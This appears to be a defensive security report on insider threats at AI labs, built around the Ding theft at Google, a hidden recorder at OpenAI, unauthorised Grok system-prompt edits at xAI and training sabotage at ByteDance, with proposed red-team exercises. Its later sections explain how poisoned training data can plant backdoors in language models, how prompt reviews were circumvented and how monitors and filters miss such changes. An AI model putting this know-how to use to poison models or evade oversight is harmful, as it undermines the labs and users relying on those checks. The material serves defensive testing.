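She moves ten records every working day for six weeks, 300 in all. Two weeks later she moves the other 700 in one afternoon. In both stages, she moves half the records as original files and half as text copied into new documents. She also follows a short script for the investigation that should come afterwards.

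| Step | What should happen | What a missed alert or check would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten records a day for six weeks | An alert when her running total passes a limit | The software judges each transfer alone, so a patient employee can take a great deal |
| Copied text instead of original files | The same alert | The software recognises file names or labels but not contents |
| 700 records in one afternoon | An analyst sees an alert within a day | The software trusts the destination, or nobody reads the alerts |
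| She gives a false work reason | The analyst checks it with her manager | A confident answer is enough to close a case |
| The analyst investigates | The search also finds the first 300 records | Investigations stop at the event that started them |
| She signs a statement that she has deleted the copies | Somebody asks her to show the deletion | The lab relies on the suspect's word |
| A colleague scans her badge while she works in another city | An alert compares the door record with her login | Nobody has connected the two sets of records, or nobody follows up |
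| Personnel staff record a resignation | Security reviews the leaver's past transfers before the last day | News of departures doesn't reach the security team in time |

The search of past transfers deserves the most attention because Google lost three weeks at that step. The lab can also track the share of records that investigators find, which will be 70 percent (700 of 1,000) if they find only the burst. The lab can fix this with little effort by adopting a standing rule that any confirmed transfer to a private account leads to a search of everything that person has sent out. The rule works only if the logs still exist. When Google searched, the oldest uploads were 19 months old, so a company that deleted its logs after a year would have lost the logs for the first seven months of uploads.

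The volunteer's manager may know enough to expose a false story. For example, the volunteer might claim that the records were for a project that doesn't exist, which her manager could quickly contradict. If the analyst never asks the manager, the lab can add that call to the steps for closing a case. If the analyst asks and the manager approves the story without thinking, the manager needs clearer guidance about what to check.

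For the badge step, the volunteer who lends her badge should be in another city, because internet addresses locate people too roughly to distinguish an office from a home a few miles away. She must also log in that day, or the system will have no login location to compare with the badge scan. Both volunteers need written permission, since lending a badge would normally be a disciplinary matter. A later section covers shared credentials more generally.

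The leaver check needs a second volunteer who has moved only a few dozen records and hasn't set off an alarm. Otherwise the lab couldn't tell whether the resignation or the earlier alert had prompted the review. Ding gave ten days' notice, and the volunteer can do the same. If the review doesn't start until the ninth day, the lab has carried it out, but the employee has had more than a week to copy files after deciding to leave.

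Undisclosed outside work is harder to stage. The control team could put up a web page naming the volunteer as the founder of an invented company and see whether the leaver check finds it. Searching for employees' private activities all year round will annoy many honest people, so a search limited to those who are leaving or already under investigation seems easier to defend. Even this limited search would have been useful at Google, which suspended Ding's access only after it learned of his conference appearance.

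### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Ding's documents left entries in Google's logs when they passed through its network, but such logs don't record a conversation in a meeting room. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco headquarters. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025. No court has convicted him, and the conduct described below is alleged.

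According to the Associated Press's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the recorder was behind a television, plugged into a USB port and hidden in toilet paper. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September. He had no authority to use the room. The criminal complaint also alleges that he used a "productivity tool" to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

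Only executives and their assistants were supposed to use the room, where they regularly discussed research, future products and relations with governments, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. Investigators also found that a chatbot account tied to Alfozan's spouse contained questions about building and hiding a recorder. OpenAI could have seen those questions only if the account was with its own service, and investigators have not publicly confirmed which chatbot it was.

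Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates the installation to around 28 September, so its staff found the recorder after about two days. They then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, it showed Alfozan entering on 5 October and looking behind the television. The same day, in another room, security staff found a bag holding his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. He first appeared in court on 13 October, charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum prison sentence of five years. The news coverage reports no later court proceedings.

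OpenAI stated that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement doesn't cover conversations, which a recorder in that room would capture. The device's storage was encrypted and security staff could not read it, so the public doesn't know what it recorded. The complaint also doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

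A security sweep, a physical search for hidden devices, found the recorder in two days. That is fast, but it isn't clear from the coverage whether OpenAI searches that room every few days or happened to search it at the right moment. If the allegations are true, the restriction on who could use the room failed. Alerts based on the queries about rooms and calendars would have been of little use, because employees look up meeting rooms all day. The queries are more useful afterwards, when investigators want to know which of the people seen near a room had been asking about it.

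### Testing a sweep with an inert device

A lab can test its sweeps by hiding a dummy recorder. The control team builds a small box that looks like a recorder but has no microphone, storage or transmitter, and puts the team's phone number inside. The team uses a dummy because a working recorder would record colleagues without their consent, which is close to the offence in the OpenAI case. The team hides the dummy behind a television or under a table and notes the time.

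How long a device stays hidden depends on how often the lab searches and how likely each search is to find it. Suppose the sweep team searches a room every T days and finds a device with probability p each time. If somebody plants the device at a random moment, the first search comes T/2 days later on average. Each failed search adds another T days, and on average (1 − p)/p searches fail before one succeeds. The average time to find the device is therefore T(1/p − 1/2) days.

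With a weekly search that finds half of all devices, a device goes undetected for 10.5 days on average. With a search every 30 days that finds 90 percent, the average is about 18 days. A lab with a limited budget may therefore do better with frequent, quick searches than with rare, thorough ones. However, the formula assumes that each search is equally likely to find a device that earlier searches missed. If the sweep team never looks behind the televisions, it will never find a device there, however often it searches. The control team should therefore use several kinds of hiding place and record which ones the sweep team misses. It should also vary the search dates, because an employee who can see the room's calendar can remove a device before a scheduled search.

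An inert dummy tests only whether searchers can find it by sight or touch. Some sweep teams also use equipment that detects radio signals, which an inert dummy doesn't emit. To test that equipment, a lab could use a second dummy that sends a harmless radio signal but still records nothing, once its lawyers have approved the design.

The test should continue after someone finds the dummy. Removing a real device may spoil fingerprints and warn whoever planted it, and OpenAI got its camera footage because somebody came back to check behind the television. The control team can see whether the finder leaves the dummy in place, whom the finder calls, and how soon investigators can list everyone who entered the room. It can also hide a second dummy in another room, since a good investigator would keep looking after the first find, as with the earlier uploads at Google.

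Before the search, a volunteer without permission can try to enter the room. If her badge opens the door, the list of permissions is wrong. If she gets in by following someone who holds the door, the lock is fine, but staff need reminding to question people who follow them in. The cheapest defence against someone who does get in may be to block the television's unused USB ports. A hidden recorder would then have to run on a battery, which would limit how long it could work or make it bigger and easier to find.

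### Why know-how is harder to protect and to test

A hidden microphone is hardly any threat to model weights, since nobody reads a terabyte of numbers aloud in a meeting. It is a serious threat to what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for stealing these insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

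- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside the building
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

How exposed an insight is depends largely on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A trick that takes two sentences to explain is easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, and may be worth more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. They give the example of the attention mechanism, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call even though it is central to the transformer, the design behind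 today's language models.

The same insight can also exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and securing the code and the document doesn't protect what those people remember. For this reason, the report doesn't assign particular controls to particular kinds of insight. It describes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five grades of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level adds measures to RAND's weight level of the same number, though a lab can aim for a different level for each asset.

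ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and separation between parts of the network. ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such limits would hurt research more than equivalent protections for weights would, because weights can be kept in a few guarded places, while researchers have to talk to each other.

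All five levels rely on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. The material Ding took was mostly about chips and data-centre software, which is at the edge of RAND's definition, but it was similarly compact. Google restricted access by job. Ding's duties included software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company, yet he also took detailed specifications of the chips that Google designs itself. Narrower compartments might have reduced what he could take, but they would not have stopped him from taking the documents he needed for his work.

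The ranking of threats is based on the opinions of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed separately. They ranked human sources first, especially employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences or among friends. They also rated some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale, so small differences between scores mean little.

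Defences for know-how are harder to test than defences for model weights, for the same reasons that know-how is harder to protect. A tester can measure how much of a decoy weight file leaves the lab, but a single paragraph may contain an entire research secret, and there may be no log entry to show that it left. A tester also can't ask a researcher to leak a real insight. A lab can still test how easily someone could reach an insight and whether employees notice when someone approaches them for it.

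In the simplest exercise, a tester lists the design documents that an ordinary researcher's account can open and asks her manager which of them she needs. If she can open 400 and needs 60, the other 340 show how far the lab is from limiting access to those who need it. A second exercise checks whether an internal AI assistant reveals restricted material. The control team writes a document about an invented technique, restricts it to one group, and asks the assistant about it from an account outside that group. Any correct detail in the answer counts as a leak, and the lab can repeat the question automatically after every change to the assistant.

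To test defences against leaks through conversation, a lab can hire someone to call employees, posing as a recruiter or conference organiser, and ask about a project that doesn't exist. The lab should measure how many employees report the call to security, and how soon. Silence about the fake project isn't proof of discretion, because the employees have nothing to reveal. The exercise also tests only approaches from strangers, so it doesn't cover a researcher who explains a real result to a friend over dinner.

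## Changing a production prompt: the Grok cases of 2025

An insider can also harm a lab without taking anything, by changing how its product behaves. This happened twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Both times, somebody changed Grok's system prompt without permission, and X users discovered the result.

### The February and May changes

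In February, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of Grok's instructions. According to VentureBeat, they included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). He also said that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved. xAI didn't say when the change was made, so outsiders can't tell how long the line was in use.

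According to Reason (2025), Babuschkin also wrote that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that he wished the person had talked to him first. He treated a second opinion as a courtesy. If the employee could choose whether to ask, xAI either had no rule requiring a second person's approval or did not enforce it.

The May change was much more visible. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. Grok began bringing up largely unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025)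 reports that this lasted "a few hours", and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* puts it at "several hours". xAI did not give an end time.

In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI wrote that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI did not explicitly blame an employee, but it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that one had. Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but this isn't evidence, because a chatbot has no inside knowledge of its maker's investigation.

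xAI therefore had a review rule by May, and somebody got around it. The company did not explain how. The person may have had an administrator's right to skip the review, or may have found a route to the live prompt that the review didn't cover. These would need different repairs.

xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

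### Whether xAI kept its promises

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a faulty update rather than an unauthorised one. According to its account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a change to code outside the prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July brought discarded instructions back into use. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Extra checks on prompt edits would probably have missed this change, because nobody had edited the prompt itself.

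The faulty update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI wrote that it had noticed the bad answers that morning, so Grok kept replying for at least three hours after staff knew of the problem. If the round-the-clock team existed by then, it either missed the problem overnight or had few bad answers to find until the morning.

xAI did publish its prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, listed the contents of the public collection in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It included the prompts for Grok 4 and for the bot on X. But the lines that xAI blamed for the July episode had never appeared there, as the software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. Before xAI explained itself, he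 had guessed at the cause from the published prompts and picked different lines. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

By 2026 xAI seems to have stopped publishing updates to its prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, dates the last update to December 2025. It seems unlikely that xAI left its prompts unchanged for the next five months, since it had rewritten them within days in July 2025. The index still lists xAI as publishing its prompts, and found that seven of the nine companies it assessed disclose none for their deployed models. In the spring of 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

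No public evidence shows whether xAI tightened its reviews. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that a different review process lapsed at Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. The case is weak evidence about Grok's prompts, but it is a good reason to check regularly that a review process is still running.

The evidence on monitoring is also thin. VentureBeat (2025) reported that in November 2025 users found Grok praising Musk absurdly, for instance by calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts. Neither report establishes whether xAI's monitors noticed before the public did. HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη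 Washington Post*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that xAI's safety team had only a few members at one stage. Keeping one person on duty around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes more than four full-time staff, so a team of that size could hardly have done the monitoring alone. xAI may have given the job to other people.

### Why a prompt is an easy target

Retraining a model to change its behaviour takes data, time and a large amount of computing power. A prompt is a short piece of ordinary text, and an edit to it takes effect with the next conversation. A prompt can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. For example, OpenAI built ChatGPT's "study mode", which turns the chatbot into a patient tutor, from custom instructions that Willison found were not very long.

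Labs often guard prompts less strictly than code, probably because an edit looks like a mere change of wording. Careless changes to code are also easier to catch, because they often stop the program from running or fail an automatic test. A model will accept any text as a prompt, so a bad edit shows up only in the model's answers.

Reviewers can't rely on a strange line standing out, because legitimate system prompts contain strange lines too. Willison quotes an instruction to OpenAI's coding tool Codex never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. He also quotes a notice in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about an export-control dispute that happened after the model was trained. A reviewer who sees lines like these every month will get used to approving odd lines, including political ones.

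### A simulated prompt change

A lab can stage a prompt change with little risk because the altered text can be harmless. The details of the design below are invented.

The volunteer is an engineer whose job includes editing prompts. She prepares two instructions. The broad one imitates the May change by making the chatbot mention an imaginary lighthouse in answers to unrelated questions. The narrow one imitates the February change by making it ignore a made-up website when someone asks about an invented company. The control team keeps a copy of both so it can recognise and remove them.

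She begins on a staging copy, a private duplicate of the product that developers use for testing. This is the safest place to test the approval rules, but many labs won't run their live monitoring there. The exercise then moves to production, where a switch gives the altered prompt only to test accounts. The control team first confirms that an ordinary account still gets the approved prompt.

| Checkpoint | Expected result | What failure means |
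|---|---|---|
| The volunteer submits the new line as a "wording fix" | The reviewer asks what it is for and rejects it | Reviewers read the description and not the text |
| She tries to approve and deploy it herself | The system refuses and logs the attempt | One person can change what every user sees |
| She edits the text after a colleague has approved it | The approval lapses | Approval belongs to the request, whatever the text becomes |
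| She adds the line through other code or a settings page | The same review applies | The review covers only one route to the model |
| The altered prompt goes live for test accounts | An alert within 5 minutes shows the difference and the account responsible | The lab knows what it approved but not what is running |
| Automatic tests question the chatbot | They flag the lighthouse and the missing website | Users will be the first to notice |
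| An alert arrives at 3 a.m. | Someone with authority to act responds within 15 minutes | The lab has monitoring but nobody to act on it |
| The defenders undo the change | Every server uses the approved prompt within 10 minutes | The lab can't quickly limit the damage |

If a control stops the volunteer, the control team makes the change itself, as in the simulated theft of weights. The night-time alert should be tested at night, since the May change went in at 3:15 a.m. and the July update at 11 p.m.

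### Comparing the live prompt with the approved one

Software can make this comparison every few minutes by computing a short fingerprint of each text, known as a hash. If the texts differ by even one character, their hashes will almost certainly differ.

However, the software has to check the text that the model actually reads. According to xAI's GitHub page, its prompts are written mainly in Jinja, a language for templates with gaps that a program fills in later. The finished text may also contain the date, details of the user and instructions from other parts of the system. A comparison of stored files could therefore have passed in July while the discarded instructions were reaching Grok. The lab should capture the full text just before it enters the model. It can prevent false alarms from ordinary variation by fixing or masking the date and using a test account whose details never change.

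People who edit prompts should not be able to alter the approved copy or switch off the check that compares it with the production prompt. Otherwise an insider could make the same change to both texts, and they would still match.

### What behavioural tests can catch

A behavioural test puts questions to the chatbot and examines the answers. Its chance of catching a change depends mostly on the share of ordinary questions the change affects. If that share is f and the test asks n ordinary questions at random, the chance that at least one answer shows the change is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

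If the lighthouse turns up in a fifth of all answers, 50 questions will almost certainly reveal it. If the narrow instruction affects one question in a thousand, 50 questions will reveal it only about 5 percent of the time, and the lab would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the lab recognises every affected answer. An answer that leaves out one source looks normal, whereas an unexpected lighthouse is obvious. It helps to ask the same questions under the approved prompt and compare the two sets of answers.

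Random questions are therefore a poor way to find a change like the one in February. A lab will do better with a fixed list of subjects on which someone might want to change the model's answers, such as the lab's owners, its rivals and prominent politicians. Asking Grok every day who spreads misinformation on X would have had a good chance of exposing the February instruction.

### How long a rollback takes

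Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. The control team should time it from the decision to undo the change until every server has the approved prompt. It should also check conversations already open, since these may keep the changed instructions.

Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 replies a minute. With a comparison every 5 minutes and a 10-minute rollback, a bad prompt affects at most about 15,000 replies, if someone acts on the alert at once. If the prompt stayed live for 16 hours, the length of the July episode, it would affect 960,000. A faster rollback makes little difference if detection is slow. If nobody notices for 8 hours, cutting the rollback from 10 minutes to 1 prevents less than 2 percent of the bad replies.

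xAI ran a series of experiments in July to find which lines had caused the behaviour. A lab shouldn't need to know this before it acts, provided that it can restore everything that shapes the answers, including the surrounding code. Restoring the prompt file alone would probably not have helped xAI. The lab should also record which version of the prompt produced each reply. Replies on X are public posts and stay up after the rollback, so somebody has to find and delete the bad ones.

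### The limits of published prompts and second reviewers

A lab still needs to do most of this work even if it publishes its prompts or requires two reviewers for each change. Publication can help. Users caught the February change because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions, and an employee who expects the public to read an edit may hesitate to make it. But the public can react only after the change has gone live. An insider who bypasses the review also has no reason to update the public copy, so publication helps only if software copies the text from the live system.

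Requiring a second reviewer, as two-party authorisation does for model weights, would probably have stopped the February employee, who seems to have meant well. It is less effective against two people who collude. Comparing the live prompt with the approved one won't reveal their change, because it was approved. Only the behavioural tests, or a later reader who had no part in the decision, might find it.

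The system can make collusion harder by choosing the reviewer at random. If one of 20 eligible reviewers is colluding with the insider, the insider has a 5 percent chance of getting that person. The chance rises to about 40 percent over ten attempts if each one draws a new reviewer, so a request resubmitted after a rejection should go back to the same reviewer. The lab can test this with a second volunteer who has agreed to approve whatever the first one sends. How the reviewer is chosen doesn't matter much if the order comes from an executive for whom all the reviewers work.

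Emergencies create another gap, because most labs will want a way to skip the review if a chatbot starts praising Hitler at midnight and the second reviewer is asleep. The safest rule is to let one person restore an earlier approved version or switch the chatbot off, but not add new text. If the lab allows new text, it should expire after a few hours unless a second person approves it. To test this, the volunteer declares a false emergency at night and tries to add the lighthouse instruction.

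The hardest problem is that the prompt only partly determines an answer. In July 2025 Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model had inferred it should agree with him or with xAI. Two reviewers could have read every line of the prompt without predicting this. OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to have had hidden instructions when outside developers used it. Willison found that it could give the date although he hadn't supplied it, and another user extracted what looked like a hidden prompt with a numerical setting for the level of detail in answers. Willison could not confirm that the text was genuine, but if it was, changing one digit would alter answers for a great many users and give a reviewer almost nothing to read.

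A lab should therefore put all such settings, including search rules, filters and the choice of model, under the same review as the prompt. Training matters too. Willison relays a comment from Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt alone explained the July episode because he thought a similar edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, training a model well limits what an insider can do with one sentence in its prompt. A lab can test how its own model responds to hostile prompts by trying them on the staging copy, where no user will see the answers.

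## Sabotaging training: the ByteDance intern case

An insider can damage a model while the lab is still training it. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with a training project. A court has since reportedly ruled against him, but he and the company give different accounts of what he did.

### What ByteDance confirmed and what it denied

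ByteDance confirmed the dismissal on 19 October 2024, the day after a report about it spread on the messaging app WeChat. According to BBC News' *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024), the company accused the intern of "maliciously interfering" with a model's training and informed his university and industry bodies. Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* reports that ByteDance described the target as a research project. The company said the incident had not affected its commercial operations or its large language models.

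Online posts made more dramatic claims, which *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* summarises. They said the intern had disrupted a run on more than 8,000 Nvidia H100 processors because he was unhappy with how the company shared out resources, and they put the damage in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the claims about 8,000 processors and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated, according to TechNode (2024). The headline of Fortune's article, Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), nevertheless gave $10 million as a fact.

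ByteDance then sued a former intern surnamed Tian, accusing him of altering code to disrupt internal model training, Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The company asked the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* names him as Tian Keyu, a postgraduate at Peking University, and describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models. This seems to conflict with ByteDance's earlier statement, although an attack on shared infrastructure could have left the commercial models unharmed.

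At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, 8,000 processors cost $16,000 an hour. A loss of $10 million would mean wasting all of them for about 26 days, which seems a long time for a large team to overlook. The sum ByteDance claimed in court would cover just under three days. But a company might claim only the losses it can prove, so this doesn't settle how much ByteDance lost.

Tian later gave Bloomberg his own account, which IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* relayed on 8 October 2026. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the claim. He also lost all his wages. Tian admitted acting wrongly. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and also described this as retaliation. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment about the dismissal. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* gives the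 same outcome but also relies on Bloomberg, so it isn't independent confirmation.

It therefore remains unclear whether Tian altered code, as the lawsuit alleged, or only stopped a colleague's program. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to processors, should have logged any command to stop a program, and the code's change history should show any alteration. ByteDance has not published either record or explained how it discovered the interference. The word "intern" may also understate Tian's experience, because he had worked there for three years.

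### Why a deliberate fault looks like a bug

Large training runs often stop for innocent reasons, such as a failed processor, a loose network cable or a full disk. If each processor fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,000 has a failure about every five and a half hours, or four to five a day. An insider who stopped one extra run a day would be hard to notice from the daily count, because chance alone typically moves it by about two. The sabotage would be easier to notice over 30 days, because it would add 30 stops to an expected 131, while chance typically moves that total by only about 11.

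A lab that counts failures over weeks could therefore see a pattern that it would miss by looking at any single day. It can learn more by recording a cause for every stop, because a broken processor usually leaves a hardware error, whereas a cancelled job leaves a command and an account name. An analyst can then set the hardware failures aside and examine the stops that a person caused or that nobody can explain.

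Disappointing results are also normal, because many research ideas don't work. A researcher whose model scores badly will probably look for her own mistake first. Nobody knows in advance how good the model should be, so she has no correct score to compare hers with.

Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores, because training involves random choices. Suppose scores on some test vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, and a deliberate fault also lowers the score by half a point. The lab would need about 16 runs with the fault and 16 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is feasible for small models, but hardly for the lab's largest.

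### Wasted computing, worse models and hidden behaviour

An insider who only wants to waste computing power can stop training jobs or slow them down. The lab loses time and money, but the model is usually unharmed once the run resumes from a saved snapshot. Tian's own account fits this description. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider attacks on training infrastructure "quite plausible" but exclude them from their work, which concerns tampering with the model.

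A second aim is to make the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this model sabotage and consider it relatively easy to detect with performance monitoring and standard tests of ability. They are probably right about sudden damage, such as random noise added to the weights, because the model's error rate jumps compared with the last snapshot. They are less convincing about a fault that was present from the start, such as a badly chosen setting, because the lab has no healthy snapshot from the same run to compare against. A poor test score also doesn't show whether anyone caused it deliberately.

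The third aim is to plant hidden behaviour, which Banerjee and Aarne call model subversion. An example is a backdoor, a response that the model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model can still score well on every ordinary test, since those tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. An insider could plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, that is, adding examples designed to teach the unwanted response.

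### How few documents can plant a backdoor

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents. These documents paired a trigger phrase with random text to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Banerjee and Aarne report that about 250 documents were enough across this range of sizes. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of its data.

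So few poisoned documents are hard to find by reading samples. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random from a training set of 250 million has about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the 250. Automatic filters can check every document, but Banerjee and Aarne show why even a good one may not be enough. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to add 250,000 instead of 250. In the hypothetical training set they use, which has 100 trillion tokens, 250,000 documents would still be well under a thousandth of a percent of the data.

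However, the experiment only taught models to produce gibberish on cue, which is a simple behaviour. It doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as writing insecure code only for certain customers. The models were also small. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a few samples might poison a model of any size, but their hypothetical model has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest one in the experiment. They also acknowledge that later stages of training might remove a behaviour planted earlier.

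Outsiders can poison public web pages and hope a lab collects them. Insiders matter more in post-training, when a lab teaches the model how to respond, because most of that data is private. An insider may also be able to read the filters and see what they miss. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that labs check post-training data less strictly than web data. They cite an experiment called *Phantom Transfer*, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

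For this reason, recording who added the data looks like a better defence against insiders than inspecting it. A log entry showing that an engineer added 250 records without approval is useful even if nobody can see anything wrong with them.

### Tracing a fault to an account

Banerjee and Aarne propose that labs limit who can change datasets, require several people to approve each change, and keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite. They also recommend tamper-proof logs of every change to the data, including additions and filtering. The filters need the same protection, since an insider who weakens one can let poisoned data through. The lab can test a filter by planting known bad samples and checking whether the filter catches them.

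The most complete log would also save the model after every training step, with the data and settings used. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. If each snapshot took 1 terabyte and a run had 100,000 steps, the lab would need 100 petabytes for one model. The lab could use less storage by saving a snapshot every few hours, plus a small record of the settings, the code version and the order of the data.

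Investigators can use these records to trace a problem to its cause. They first find the last snapshot that behaves normally and list every change to data, settings and code since then. Next they rerun the training from that snapshot with only half the changes. If the problem recurs, the cause is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. They then repeat the process on the half containing the cause, which takes six rounds to find the responsible change among 64.

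This works if a single change caused the problem and its effect is larger than the random variation between runs. Repeating runs exactly would remove that variation, but training on large clusters rarely repeats exactly. Banerjee and Aarne list repeatable training as a subject for further research.

Investigators can then use the change history to find which account made the change. They need other evidence to establish whether the account's owner meant to cause harm, such as a false reason given for the change or a second unexplained fault traced to the same account.

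### A simulation with seeded faults

A lab can test whether its staff could do all this by deliberately introducing harmless faults. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running such exercises on a replica of the training pipeline, because an attack on a real run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They accept that a replica is less realistic and aren't sure it is realistic enough.

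The details below are invented. The copy trains a model small enough to finish in a few hours. It has its own storage and credentials, so nothing in it can reach a real run, but it uses the same scheduler, review rules and logging software as the real pipeline.

Ten engineers work on the copy for two weeks. The control team secretly asks two of them to introduce 12 faults, four each in data, configuration and code. All ten, including these two volunteers, also introduce a total of 24 ordinary bugs taken from the lab's old bug reports. If the volunteers introduced only sabotage, the blue team could stop investigating them after finding the first fault.

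The control team records each fault in a sealed list, with a fingerprint of the changed file and instructions for undoing the change. It shouldn't put a visible label in the file, because the defenders could then find every fault with a simple search.

| Place | Seeded fault | Innocent cause with a similar effect | Record that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 250 fake records that teach the model to answer a made-up phrase with a nonsense word | A supplier delivers a corrupted batch | Log of who added and approved each record |
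| Data | Swapped labels in one file | An export program mixes up two columns | Fingerprints of the file before and after each change |
| Configuration | A training setting altered after approval | A typing error in the settings file | Comparison of approved and running settings |
| Configuration | A queue setting that stops a colleague's run | A machine fails | The scheduler's commands and account names |
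| Code | A function that skips part of the data | A counting mistake in the same function | Signed history of code changes |

The blue team starts with what it would have in ordinary work, usually a failed run or a disappointing score. It has to find the change that caused it, trace that change to an account, judge whether it was deliberate and restore a clean state. One volunteer also tries to delete her own entry from the copy's log. The system should refuse and record the attempt, since an insider who can edit the log can end the investigation.

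Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving the attackers full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time in the first rounds, then reducing these advantages. The lab can then see at what point its defenders begin to succeed, and so which restrictions it needs.

### Scoring the exercise

The share found is the fraction of the control team's seeded faults that the blue team identifies. The blue team must name the change itself, because reporting that a run "looks wrong" leaves most of the investigation still to do. The share attributed is the fraction of all seeded faults that the blue team traces to the correct account. If the team finds 9 of 12 faults and traces 6, the scores are 75 and 50 percent. Dividing 6 by 9 would give 67 percent and leave out the three faults that nobody found. Twelve faults give only a rough estimate, as a later section explains.

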